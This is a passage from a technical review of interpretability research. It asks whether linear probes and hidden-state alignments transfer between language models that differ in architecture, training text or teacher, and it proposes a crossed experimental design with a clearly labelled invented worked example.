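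This difference in shape could stop a probe from transferring between Pythia and Mamba even if both represent the property in a similar way. A rotation cannot turn a space with one dominant direction into an evenly spread one, and in anchor coordinates the dominant direction may determine most of the angles. A least-squares map can correct the difference. So can whitening the hidden states before fitting the rotation, which rescales each model's states to vary equally in every direction.

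The dominant direction does not seem to contain much of the models' factual information. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained native probes to read facts, such as a person's occupation, and limited how many dimensions each probe could use. Probes on the two models had similar accuracy at each limit, and removing the directions with the most variation reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both models.

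Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also compared the ten nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 tokens in the two models and found a high overlap at matching depths. After about 4 percent of its training, Pythia already overlapped this much with the fully trained Mamba. The overlap must therefore rest on regularities that can be learned from a small part of the Pile, which makes it less likely to depend on particular documents. Models might well learn the same regularities from a different corpus, but this experiment did not include one.

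After whitening, the two models had a higher CKA on facts of one kind, such as capital cities, than on general text. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that the models arrange individual concepts similarly but differ overall. Sample size could explain some of this contrast, because the chance level of CKA rises as the sample shrinks. Unrelated, evenly spread data of width 2,048 would score 0.17 on their 10,000 general tokens, but 0.67 on a set of 1,000 facts.

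### Mamba among four transformers

The five-model experiment by Gabriel and colleagues lets us compare the effect of a shared corpus with that of a shared architecture. It included Pythia-1.4B, Mamba-1.4B and three transformers from other developers, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B. For each of 160 short texts, they checked whether its nearest neighbour among the other texts was the same in two models. They did this with two separately written sets of texts. The table gives the share of matches at the last layer, where chance is 0.006.

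| Pairs | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Two transformers (six pairs) | 0.388 | 0.474 |
| Mamba and a transformer (four pairs) | 0.230 | 0.306 |

In both sets, all four pairs that included Mamba ranked below all six pairs of transformers. Pythia and Mamba share a corpus and a tokenizer, but they agreed less than any two of the four transformers, each from a different developer. By this measure, at this layer, sharing an architecture was associated with more similarity than sharing a corpus.

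The result depends heavily on the layer and the method. Three quarters of the way through the models, the difference between the two groups of pairs was at most 0.014. At the last layer, Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo all rearranged the texts considerably, partly in the same way, while Mamba changed little. Gabriel and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all tokens, and note that this may put Mamba at a disadvantage.

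When Gabriel and colleagues used linear maps to find a text's counterpart in another model, Mamba did not stand out from the transformers. The most accurate of the 20 maps, at 97 percent, linked Mamba and SmolLM2. The researchers suggest that Mamba's hidden states differ from those of the transformers mainly in rotation or scale. In their shared space, which allows only rotations, the weakest pair was Mamba and Qwen.

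The middle layers differed more, even between transformers. Two directions accounted for at least 98 percent of the variation in these layers in each transformer, compared with 10 to 20 percent in Mamba. Such differences in shape may help explain why rotations did much worse than free linear maps at these depths. Testing only rotations in the middle layers could therefore greatly underestimate how well probes transfer between architectures.

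### A property that depends on the architecture

For some properties, sharing a corpus is clearly not enough. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, gave models a list of 35 keys with their values and asked for the value of one key. They then trained native linear probes on the last token's hidden state to predict where in the list that key had been, out of 11 possible positions. These are the results at each model's best layer for models trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer:

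| Model | Architecture | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Transformer | 99.3% |
| Mamba-1.4B | State-space | 59.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 99.8% |
| Mamba-2.8B | State-space | 70.7% |
| Mamba2-2.7B | State-space | 79.8% |
| Mamba2Attn-2.7B | Hybrid | 99.9% |

Random guessing would be correct 9.1 percent of the time. A state-space model has to fit the whole list into its running state. Across all the state-space models tested, probes did worst on keys from the middle of the list. Adding some attention layers to Mamba2 almost eliminated the errors.

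A position probe carried from Pythia to Mamba would probably do badly because Mamba's hidden state contains less of the information. In GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, the transferred probes failed even though native probes could recover the information. Truth and sentiment may depend less on exact recall of earlier tokens, and the native fact probes of Ben-Artzy and Schwartz did about equally well on both architectures. The effect of architecture therefore has to be established separately for each property.

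Hoang and colleagues note that their models differ in training history as well as architecture, and call for experiments that match the training. Fu and colleagues ran such an experiment on how models represent numbers. They trained a transformer, two recurrent networks with a fixed-size state (Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet), and an LSTM, which is an older kind of recurrent network. They then trained linear probes to read a number's last digit from its token's vector before the first layer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 72 on the transformer, 70 on Gated DeltaNet and 80 on Mamba-2, but close to 0 on the LSTM. With a different optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training), the transformer rose to 85 and Mamba-2 fell to 77. A small difference between two architectures may therefore come from the optimizer, so a fair test should try more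 than one.

### Does architecture predict alignment better than the developer?

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared four models without matching their training text. Three, Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, are decoder-only transformers, in which each token draws only on earlier ones. The fourth is the transformer encoder of FLAN-T5-base, in which each token also draws on later ones.

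In the middle layers, the three decoder-only models had a CKA of 0.16 to 0.42 with one another, but only 0.01 to 0.11 with FLAN-T5. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that, by this measure, architecture family predicted alignment better than developer or training data source. Nearest-neighbour agreement ranged from 0.19 to 0.43 among the decoder-only models and from 0.10 to 0.40 with FLAN-T5, so it did not separate the groups.

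The evidence for even the narrower conclusion is weak. Each of the four models comes from a different developer, so no pair can show the effect of sharing a developer. FLAN-T5 is the only encoder, and it also has a different tokenizer, training objective and corpus. The comparison used only 24 pairs of words or phrases, too few for a reliable CKA. Untrained versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 had a CKA over 0.8, compared with less than 0.02 for the trained models, whereas nearest-neighbour agreement was higher after training.

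Cárdenas Piepereit then trained small neural networks to convert one model's hidden state for a question into another model's hidden state for the same question. Between the decoder-only models, the converted state was closest to the state for the correct question, out of 20, in 45 to 50 percent of cases. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, the match was correct in only 5 percent of cases, which is the chance level. The networks were nonlinear, so their success between decoder-only models does not show that a linear probe would transfer.

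The last experiment tested whether a converted hidden state could affect the target model's output. Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the state while the model generated text, and checked whether the text resembled the original question more than the 19 others. This worked in 7 of 30 trials from Qwen2 to Phi-3, compared with none when the inserted state came from the wrong question. It never worked from Qwen2 or Phi-3 to Mistral, although the converted states had matched Mistral's own just as well. The 30 trials used only ten questions, three times each, so the one positive result (p = 0.047 after correction) is weaker than it looks. As in the steering experiments, a good match between hidden states did not guarantee an effect on the output.

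### Linear reading as a shared constraint

Transformers and Mamba models also share a design feature that could make linear probes work on both. Attention layers and Mamba layers both begin by normalizing the hidden state and multiplying it by a matrix, and both kinds of model end with a linear output layer. Training may therefore push them to store useful information in a form that a linear function, such as a linear probe, can read.

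Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, make this argument for transformers. Suppose that some later part of the model reads a feature f linearly, so that for every text c

w·h(c) = g(f(c)),

where g turns the feature's value into a number. The same direction w then reads the feature in every context. Saurez and colleagues prove that such a feature must lie in a subspace that does not depend on the context. However, the proof assumes that a linear function can read the feature, which is most of what a successful probe shows. It does not determine which features a model will store in this way.

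The argument explains why native probes might work on both architectures, but not why a probe would transfer between them. One model could store truth and sentiment in perpendicular directions, and another could store them 45 degrees apart. Linear layers could read both features in either model, but no rotation would map one pair of directions onto the other. At the last layer, however, models that share a vocabulary and make nearly the same predictions have hidden states related by a roughly linear map, as two students of one teacher do. A probe could therefore transfer there even if the models worked quite differently internally. This would help explain why Gabriel and colleagues found the closest alignment at the last layer.

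A linear output layer does not guarantee that linear probes can read a property. The LSTM trained by Fu and colleagues had such a layer, and even used the same vectors for reading and predicting numbers, yet linear probes could not read the last digit. When the researchers added residual connections, which add each layer's update to the vector it received, the probe's score rose from about 0 to 39. Transformers and Mamba models both have these connections. The architecture that current language models share therefore seems to affect which properties a linear probe can read, and comparing Pythia with Mamba cannot reveal this effect because both models have that architecture in common.

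Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, using a small nonlinear network in place of a linear output layer. The model answered about 95 percent of new problems correctly, but a linear probe on the same hidden states found the answer only about 20 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for guessing. With some other random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe worked too, so a linear arrangement was still possible without a linear output layer but no longer reliable.

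If linear reading explains why probes transfer, then in a language model with nonlinear readers throughout, native linear probes for truth should work for some seeds and fail for others, while nonlinear probes and the model's own answers stay accurate. If linear truth probes instead worked for every seed and also transferred between this model and ordinary transformers, something else would have to explain the transfer, such as the training text or the structure of language.

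## Changing the training text or the teacher while holding the architecture fixed

Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text, so comparing them cannot show whether that text caused their similarity. To find out, researchers need models of one architecture that learned from different text or different teachers. If two transformers trained on no common documents still represent the same inputs similarly, the similarity cannot depend on shared documents.

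### Models trained on different languages

One way to keep two training corpora separate is to use a different language for each. Zhou and colleagues compared Goldfish models, small transformers each trained on text in a single language. Their main comparison covered nine languages, including English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. Each model has 125 million parameters, 12 layers and 768-dimensional hidden states, and was trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text. Each has its own vocabulary and weights.

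The researchers gave each pair of models translations of the same sentences and averaged the hidden states over each sentence, with more weight on later tokens. At the last layer, the 36 pairs had an average CKA of 0.78 on one set of translations. Shuffling the sentences so that they no longer matched lowered the average to 0.17, which is the chance level for models of this width and this number of sentences. Related languages scored higher, with English and German reaching 0.82 compared with 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic.

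They then fitted a Procrustes rotation for each pair on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. With the rotation, a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other model was its translation 88.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent without it. The models therefore had different coordinates but arranged the sentences in much the same way.

Similarity also grew with every increase in training text, from 5 megabytes to 10, 100 and 1,000. The 5- and 10-megabyte runs used a smaller model, with 39 million parameters, so model size also changed between 10 and 100 megabytes.

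### What translations have in common besides meaning

A sentence and its translation usually have similar lengths and contain the same names and numerals. Shuffling the sentences breaks these links and the link in meaning, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.17 does not show how much of the similarity comes from meaning. Even two untrained networks might place sentences close together because they mention the same year, although Zhou and colleagues argue that surface statistics cannot explain the gap.

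Two of their other results make this less of a worry. Comparing aligned words instead of whole sentences removes the effect of sentence length, and the models still scored 0.38, against 0.03 after shuffling. Similarity also grew with the amount of training text, which suggests that the models learned part of it, since the names and numerals in the test sentences were the same for every model. Running the translations through untrained Goldfish models would show how much similarity remains without learning.

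The non-English corpora might also have contained some English. Zhou and colleagues classified 5,000 lines from each corpus and found at most 0.1 percent English in those used for the main comparison. That is about one megabyte per corpus, a fifth the size of the smallest models' training text, so leftover English is unlikely to explain the result.

The audit could not detect translations, however, so a German news story translated from English would count as German. Corpora in different languages also describe many of the same people, countries and events. The experiment therefore resembles comparing separately written documents about the same facts, perhaps with some translations mixed in, so shared pages are unlikely to be the main cause of the similarity. Shared facts, common structure in language and the transformer architecture could all still contribute.

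The English model trained on 1,000 megabytes was much more similar to the English model trained on 100 megabytes than to any other language's model of that size. The two English models share a language and may also share documents. The comparison cannot separate these two effects, so the experiment does not rule out that documents make a difference.

Finding the right translation is also an easier test than transferring a probe. At layer 8, in four pairs that included English, the error left by the rotation was 79 to 93 percent as large as the target's hidden states. Most of this error lay in directions along which those states vary little. The rotation could still match sentences because the directions with the most variation are enough to tell them apart. A probe that relies on a direction with less variation might still fail.

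### Moving a fact from an English model to a German one

Zhou and colleagues tested whether one model could use another's hidden states, though they did not move a probe between models. They recorded the English model's hidden states at the word "France" in a prompt such as "The capital of France is". They then rotated these states and inserted them into the German model while it read a German prompt about another country, replacing that country's hidden states from a chosen layer onwards. A trial succeeded if the German model then gave a higher probability to "Paris".

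The experiment covered 870 combinations of countries for each of five target languages. The rotated English states succeeded in 66 to 85 percent of trials, compared with a ceiling of 76 to 98 percent for states from the target model itself. Random states with the same mean and covariance succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English states did worse.

The rotations came from whole translated sentences, not prompts about capitals, so they could not have learned the answers from the task. This is good evidence that models trained on separate text can share some structure that they use, not only structure that a probe can read.

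The paper describes the German model's prediction as flipping to the new capital, but it counts a trial as a success if that capital becomes even slightly more likely, so the success rates are less impressive than they look. If the rotated state conveyed only "some country" and erased which country the prompt was about, the original capital would become less likely and many others might become more likely, including the new one. Checking whether the new capital gains more probability than the capitals of countries that appear in neither prompt could rule this out.

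For each language, the researchers also chose the starting layer that gave the best results. With a fixed starting layer, the success rate for German fell from 85 to 79.7 percent. They used that fixed layer to test other kinds of facts. These are the success rates for the four kinds with the most trials:

| Fact | German model's own states | Rotated English states | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|
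| A country's capital | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| A city's country | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| A country's continent | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| A landmark's city | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |

The rotated states did better than the random ones every time. The margin was widest for continents, although the rotated states succeeded only about half the time there.

### Larger models from different developers

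The Goldfish models share a design and a training procedure, which could make them unusually similar. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the CKA comparison on five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Pythia (English), Zh-Pythia (Chinese), Tucano (Portuguese), Bielik (Polish) and Minerva (Italian). Matched translations scored higher than shuffled ones in all ten model pairs, averaging 0.71 compared with 0.18 for shuffled translations.

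The paper describes these models as sharing only the aim of modelling text, but this is doubtful. Pythia and Zh-Pythia have the same architecture. Bielik uses the Qwen2.5 architecture and has the same number of layers and the same width as the multilingual Qwen2.5-1.5B, so its developers may have started from Qwen's weights. The audit for foreign text covered only the Goldfish corpora. Leaving out Bielik raises the average to 0.76, so the result does not depend on that model, but the Goldfish comparison is still better controlled. All five larger models are transformers, so neither comparison covers state-space models.

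### Why different languages could produce the same geometry

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, offer an explanation that doesn't require shared documents. They invented pairs of languages in which each sentence comes from a hidden hierarchy of symbols. The top symbol expands into two more specific symbols, each of which expands into two more, and so on until there are 16 tokens. The two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have their own lower rules and vocabularies, so a sentence and its translation have the same upper symbols but entirely different tokens, much as an English and a Japanese sentence can describe the same event.

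To predict the next token as well as possible, a model has to infer the hidden symbols. The optimal method, belief propagation, works upwards from the tokens seen so far, assigning probabilities to the symbols at each level, and then works back down to the next token. If a transformer carries out these steps in successive layers, its middle layers will encode probabilities for the upper symbols, which a sentence and its translation share.

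Small transformers trained on the invented languages behaved as the theory predicts. Translations had the most similar neighbours in the middle layers, even when one model was trained only on the first language and the other only on the second. Similarity grew with the amount of training text and the number of levels the languages shared.

The Goldfish models fit this account only partly. Similarity grew with the amount of training text and was higher for related languages, and the rotation matched sentences best between layers 6 and 8 of 12. But CKA stayed fairly level across layers, whereas the theory predicts a peak in the middle.

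### When coordinates align

The theory also distinguishes shared geometry from shared coordinates. Doshi and colleagues trained single models on both invented languages, fitted linear probes to read a shared symbol from sentences in the first language, and then applied the same probes to sentences in the second. If the two languages never appeared in the same sentence, the probes did poorly on the second language however much text the model had seen, even though the model arranged the two languages similarly.

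The probes did transfer when enough sentences mixed the two languages. If the training set has P sentences and each eligible part switches language with probability ε, the amount of mixed text is proportional to εP. The model needs a certain amount of it, so

P required ∝ 1/ε.

Lowering the mixing rate from 10 percent to 1 percent therefore means that the model needs about ten times as much text.

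Two separately trained models share no space in which mixed sentences could align their coordinates. This is consistent with probes failing when copied between Llama and Mistral.

A probe may still transfer through an alignment map. Let u stand for a model's beliefs about the shared symbols, and let a and b stand for beliefs about the symbols specific to each language. If both models store their beliefs linearly, as the theory assumes, their hidden states for a sentence and its translation are

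h₁ = (u, a)M₁ and h₂ = (u, b)M₂,

where M₁ and M₂ are matrices that lose no information. A linear map fitted on translations can recover u from either model, so a probe for a shared symbol should transfer. A probe that reads only a should fail, because the second model's hidden state contains no corresponding information. By analogy, a probe for whether a sentence describes a purchase might transfer from a German model to an English one, while a probe for a noun's grammatical gender would not. Doshi and colleagues did not test maps between separate models in this way.

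The theory assumes that languages share their abstract levels, which the invented languages do by design. Some evidence from real language supports the theory. It predicts that removing what a layer carries over from the previous one should make the remaining representations more alike across languages, and this held in most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B.

Belief propagation describes the prediction problem rather than the transformer, so a state-space model that predicted equally well would probably need much of the same information, though it could compute that information in different steps. Even transformers solved the problem in two ways. When the languages never mixed, they tended to skip the downward steps and combine everything near the end. Two models that predict equally well can therefore hold different information at the same relative depth, which could make a probe fail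 to transfer.

### Adding shared documents back in

The monolingual models show that similarity can arise without shared pages, but shared pages could still increase it. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* by training pairs of models with the same architecture on datasets of equal size and varying the share of examples the datasets had in common from none to all. They used image classifiers, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, and small GPT-style language models trained on Shakespeare or simple stories.

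CKA rose with the overlap between the models' training datasets, except in a few cases with the network that reconstructs images. Both datasets came from the same source even at zero overlap, so the rise reflects the examples the models shared rather than a change of subject.

The effect may be smaller in large language models. The image classifiers in these experiments trained on each example 70 to 100 times, which gives the example far more influence than a web page has when a language model trains on it once or twice. Li and colleagues also compared only models of the same architecture and did not transfer probes.

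Another experiment kept the training data identical and changed the task. Every image showed a coloured shape and a digit. At one extreme, one model learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the other extreme, both learned to name the shape, digit and colour. CKA rose as the tasks became more alike. Nearly all language models learn to predict the next token, and that shared task could make two models similar even if their training text had nothing in common.

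Li and colleagues conclude that similarity is strongest when both data and task overlap. They base this on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about the CKA score. It was 0.360 for data, 0.566 for the task and 0.747 for both. But mutual information does not measure how much CKA rose, and its highest possible value depends on how many levels of overlap an experiment has. The task experiment had only three. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which cause matters more.

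### How much two runs on the same text can differ

Even complete overlap leaves differences due to the random seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured how far the models' next-token probabilities differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

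KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

where p and q are two models' probabilities for each possible next token x. It is zero when the models agree exactly.

The differences did not simply shrink during training:

- Until about step 16, every model gave all tokens nearly equal probability.
- By step 256, the models had become much more alike, because they had all learned how common each token is.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use the context and grew apart again.
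- After that, the larger models slowly became more similar, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

The models' predictions improved throughout, so two models can get better at predicting text without becoming more similar. At the end of training, runs agreed well on common words and function words such as "the", but they differed more on rare words than they had at the start.

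A probe for grammar may transfer well between two seeds while a probe for facts about obscure people transfers badly, even with the same training text and teacher. The seed baseline should therefore use the same property, model size and stage of training as the main comparison. Fehlauer and colleagues measured only predictions, so their results do not show how large the difference between probes would be.

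### Models with and without a teacher

Vicidomini's test of distillation covered 14 models of up to about 3 billion parameters. He used 33 kinds of facts, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer. For each kind, he took pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they were true, and found the main direction along which the model's hidden states differed between the two. He then calculated the cosine between each pair of directions, which gives 528 cosines per model.

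Two models agree if these cosines are correlated. For example, the truth directions for mother tongue and citizenship might lie close together in both models, with the direction for manufacturers further away. Like anchor coordinates, this comparison needs no alignment map.

Noise lowers the correlation, so Vicidomini corrected for it. If repeated measurements of models A and B correlate with themselves at r₁ and r₂, then

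corrected agreement = observed agreement / √(r₁r₂).

An observed agreement of 0.70, with reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, gives a corrected agreement of 0.82. Across all 91 pairs of models, corrected agreement averaged 0.798 and was always positive.

Before running the test, Vicidomini recorded a prediction that shared distillation would explain this agreement. Llama-3.2 and Gemma-2-2B were distilled from larger teacher models, while OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama-1.1B were trained without a teacher. The table gives each model's average agreement with the 13 others.

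| Model | Teacher | Average agreement | Rank of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | No | 0.817 | 5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | No | 0.804 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 0.789 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Yes | 0.779 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | 0.761 | 13 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | Yes | 0.670 | 14 |

Truth directions had a similar arrangement in the models without a teacher and in the rest, so this arrangement does not require a teacher. This is evidence against distillation as the main cause.

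Distillation may still have an effect despite this ranking. Llama and Gemma had different teachers, so there is no particular reason to expect them to agree with each other. The differences are also small. The five Qwen2.5 models alone ranged from 0.762 to 0.860, a wider spread than the gap between OLMo and either Llama. OLMo's score is based on only the 13 kinds of facts for which its answers were accurate enough to measure. A better test would check whether models distilled from the same teacher agree with each other more than equally capable models with different teachers.

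Overlapping training text remains a possible explanation. OLMo-2-1B was trained on Dolma and TinyLlama on SlimPajama. Both are large collections that draw heavily on the web, so they could have taught the models similar associations.

Agreement was somewhat higher within families (0.861) than between them (0.786). Vicidomini interprets this difference as a real family effect. But 10 of the 15 within-family pairs consist of two Qwen2.5 models, and there are 15 pairs only if TinyLlama is counted as a Llama. TinyLlama shares Llama's design but not its weights or teacher, so "family" here mixes architecture with ancestry. Later training can matter too. Instruction tuning moved Gemma's arrangement away from the other models' arrangements but hardly changed Qwen2.5-3B's.

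Some of the agreement could come from the test sentences, because facts about languages and citizenship involve similar words in every model. Vicidomini points out that the arrangement is absent from the embedding layer, but this is uninformative because he read the hidden state at the final full stop, whose embedding is the same in every sentence. Agreement was also close to zero in an early layer, but the hidden state at the full stop may not have contained much information about the sentence by then.

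He also compares TinyLlama-1.1B with Llama-3.2-1B, which have similar designs and sizes. Native probes on both models had an AUROC of 0.831, and he concludes that distillation had no measurable effect on this property. The equal scores show that truth is equally easy to read in both models, but they are weak evidence about transfer, since the two probes may use unrelated directions. The models did differ on a narrower measure, as the single direction he extracted scored 0.748 on TinyLlama and 0.690 on Llama. They also have different numbers of layers (22 and 16), so the teacher is not the only difference between them.

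A fixed truth probe could fail even on a model with a very similar arrangement of directions, because the test sentences end differently. When Vicidomini removed the full stop from the end of each sentence, the overall truth direction turned by about 62 degrees, yet the arrangement of the 33 directions still correlated with the original at 0.775.

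## Designing a test that separates the explanations

Pythia and Mamba differ in architecture but learned from the same text, while the Goldfish models learned from different text but share an architecture. Substrate independence is a claim about models that share neither, and no experiment described so far has controlled both factors at once. An experimenter can do so by training small models in every combination of architecture and text. A complete test has eight steps:

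1. State the claim, including the property, the architectures and the retained signal that would count as success.
2. Choose a label on which the source and target models can differ.
3. Group all the models by lineage.
4. Train small models with at least two architectures, two corpora that have no documents in common, and several seeds for each combination.
5. Fit the alignment map on unlabelled text that is unrelated to the property.
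6. Freeze the probe, the rule for choosing layers and the rules for excluding models or examples.
7. Score the probe on whole lineages that played no part in the earlier steps.
8. Move the target's hidden states along the carried direction and check whether its output changes as expected.

### The claim and the label

The claim that truth probes transfer between architectures is too vague to test. A better claim would be that a truth probe from a transformer retains at least half its signal on a Mamba model trained on none of the same documents, when both models are probed at 80 percent of their depth.

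The claim also needs a minimum score for native probes, because the retained signal means little when those probes barely work. If a native probe scores 0.55 and a transferred one 0.53, the retained signal is 60 percent, but neither probe is useful. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) describes a similar problem with probes moved between 17 languages. The probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic did no better than guessing on their own languages, so they had nothing to transfer. Transfer was worse between languages whose grammars differed more (r = −0.66), as one would expect if related languages share representations. But native probes were also worse for languages that differed more from the rest (r = −0.74), which could explain part of the trend.

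An experimenter who controls the training text can train two groups of models on conflicting claims. Suppose one group's corpus places an invented town, Velmora, on the coast, and the other's places it in the mountains. A probe that reads what the target model has learned should rank "Velmora lies on the coast" and "Velmora lies in the mountains" in opposite orders in the two groups, while a probe that reads only wording or plausibility should rank them the same way in both.

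*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) has already altered a corpus in a comparable way. It replaced words in a collection of simple stories with invented ones and trained three seeds of GPT-2 small on each version. Small models may need to see each planted fact many times in different words to learn it, and native probes would show whether they had.

### Lineages and corpora

A test that holds out a model must also exclude that model's relatives from the sources. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos moved probes for harmful requests from four base models to their distilled and chat versions. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Probes would pass a test on such descendants whether or not they could transfer to an unrelated model.

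If every model starts from new random weights and trains without a teacher model, the training text is the main remaining link between models to control. Randomly splitting one collection, after removing near-duplicates, produces halves that share no documents but cover the same subjects. Collections from different sources also differ in subject and style. An experiment that uses both kinds of split could distinguish the effect of particular documents from the effect of subject matter.

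Matching the corpora by size does not make them comparable. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compares models trained on equal amounts of text from Britannica, an encyclopedia, and BabyLM, a mixture that includes dialogue and speech to children. In the 10-million-word versions, the average document has 1,089 words in Britannica and 8.6 in BabyLM, and each corpus has its own tokenizer. A transfer test should use one tokenizer throughout. The study also includes students trained with and without teachers, and a transfer test could do the same to add the teacher as a third factor.

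The experimenter should also tune each architecture separately and compare models with about equal loss on text prediction. Among the Goldfish models, Zhou and colleagues found that pairs with lower loss had more similar hidden states (rank correlation −0.43). If the Mamba models predicted text less well than the transformers, that difference in quality could look like an effect of architecture.

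Seeds should change the starting weights and the order of the documents, but not which documents the model reads. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tests combinations of changes to a small transformer and repeats each selected combination with new seeds, which change both the starting weights and the portion of the corpus that the model reads. In a transfer test, this would mix the effect of different training text into the seed baseline.

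### Which existing models fit the design

The closest existing set is the Parc models, which Michaelov and colleagues trained to study model behaviour. The set covers three architectures, with six seeds for each and a single tokenizer. Every model was trained on 2.1 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and the weights are public. The study's only models trained on the Pile are Pythia transformers. Wang and colleagues used public Mamba and RWKV models trained on the Pile, which partly supply the missing architectures.

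| Architecture | OpenWebText | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6 seeds | 10 seeds |
| Mamba-130M | 6 seeds | 1 model |
| RWKV-169M | 6 seeds | 1 model |

The two columns also differ in the amount of training. The finished Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens. Their checkpoints at step 1,000 had been trained on about as many tokens as the Parc models, but were less than 1 percent of the way through their training schedule. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no earlier Mamba or RWKV models with public checkpoints, so those two architectures have no such match.

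The two corpora overlap as well. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) finds exact matches in the Pile for half of OpenWebText's distinct documents. They overlap because the Pile contains OpenWebText2, which extends the original collection beyond its end date of December 2017, according to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*. OpenWebText2 makes up 10 percent of the Pile by weight and appears twice in each pass through the data, according to *The Pile* by Gao, Biderman and colleagues. The shared documents are only about 3 percent of the Pile's distinct documents, but exact matching misses copies with different formatting. A successful transfer between a Parc transformer and a Mamba model trained on the Pile could therefore still depend on shared pages.

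Parc models with the same seed were trained on the same OpenWebText sequences in the same order, whatever their architecture. Each run covered only about a quarter of the corpus, so models with different seeds may have been trained on partly different documents. Comparisons between architectures should therefore use different seeds, as comparisons within an architecture must.

Training the missing models would take little compute. Michaelov's model card, *Parc-Mamba (Seed 5)*, gives about 42 hours per run on A100 graphics processors, so training six Pythia and six Mamba models on a second corpus would take about 500 hours. That corpus could be the Pile without OpenWebText2 or any near-duplicates of OpenWebText pages. Planting invented facts would require retraining the OpenWebText models too, for a total of about 1,000 hours.

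Two other public sets of models can extend parts of the design, though neither includes a state-space model. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* lists five GPT-2 Small and five GPT-2 Medium models trained on OpenWebText, which provide more seeds and a second transformer design. *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues, 2025) covers one transformer design trained on eight datasets, at sizes from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters. These models could show how the effect of training text changes with model size, once someone has measured the overlap between the datasets.

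### Running the transfer

The experimenter should fit the alignment map on text that is absent from both training corpora and unrelated to the property being probed, because fitting the map on task texts can amount to training a new probe. Michaelov and colleagues have published more than 150,000 words in sentence contexts that occur in neither OpenWebText nor the Pile, and these would suit a truth probe. The experimenter should then use the same map and layers to run the controls for chance, wording and untrained networks.

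Bakker and Louizos fixed the probes and the choice of source model before adding models from outside their original groups. A crossed experiment can go further by using half of the seeds to choose the layer rule and the map, then scoring the other half once. It also needs rules for exclusions. Michaelov and colleagues reasonably left out one GPT-2 Medium seed because of a known fault, but an experimenter who chose exclusions after seeing the transfer scores could remove the failures.

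The frozen procedure should then face models from lineages outside the experiment. Its last step is an intervention, such as adding a sentiment direction to the target's hidden states and checking whether the next words become more positive. The experimenter should repeat this with the target's own direction and with a random direction, all of the same length, and calculate

share of effect = (carried − random) / (native − random).

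For the refusal direction that Kim and Han imported into Mistral, the share is (22 − 3)/(31 − 3), or 68 percent.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an experimenter trains transformers and Mamba models on corpora A and B, with six seeds for each combination, and moves a probe between every pair of models. These are the average retained signals:

| | Same text | Different text |
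|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Different architecture | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The architecture effect is the average gain from sharing an architecture. The gain is 0.10 when the models also share text and 0.15 when they do not:

architecture effect = ½[(0.90 − 0.80) + (0.70 − 0.55)] = 0.125.

The data effect is the average gain from sharing text:

data effect = ½[(0.90 − 0.70) + (0.80 − 0.55)] = 0.225.

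The interaction measures whether the gain from one factor depends on the other:

interaction = (0.90 − 0.80) − (0.70 − 0.55) = −0.05.

Shared text matters more than shared architecture in this example, but more than half of the signal remains without either. This remaining signal cannot come from shared documents or from anything found only in transformers or only in Mamba. It could come from common structure in language or from design features that both architectures have.

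If the last cell fell from 0.55 to 0, which is chance, and the other three stayed the same, the architecture effect would be 0.40, the data effect 0.50 and the interaction −0.60. The probe would transfer well between models that share text or architecture, but not at all between models that share neither. The experiment would give no support to substrate independence, even though a probe moved between a transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same text kept 80 percent of its signal.

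An experiment without the "neither" cell cannot distinguish these two cases. The comparison between Pythia and Mamba covers the left column of the table, and the Goldfish comparison covers the top right cell. Even if both showed high similarity, similarity in the "neither" cell could still be high or low.

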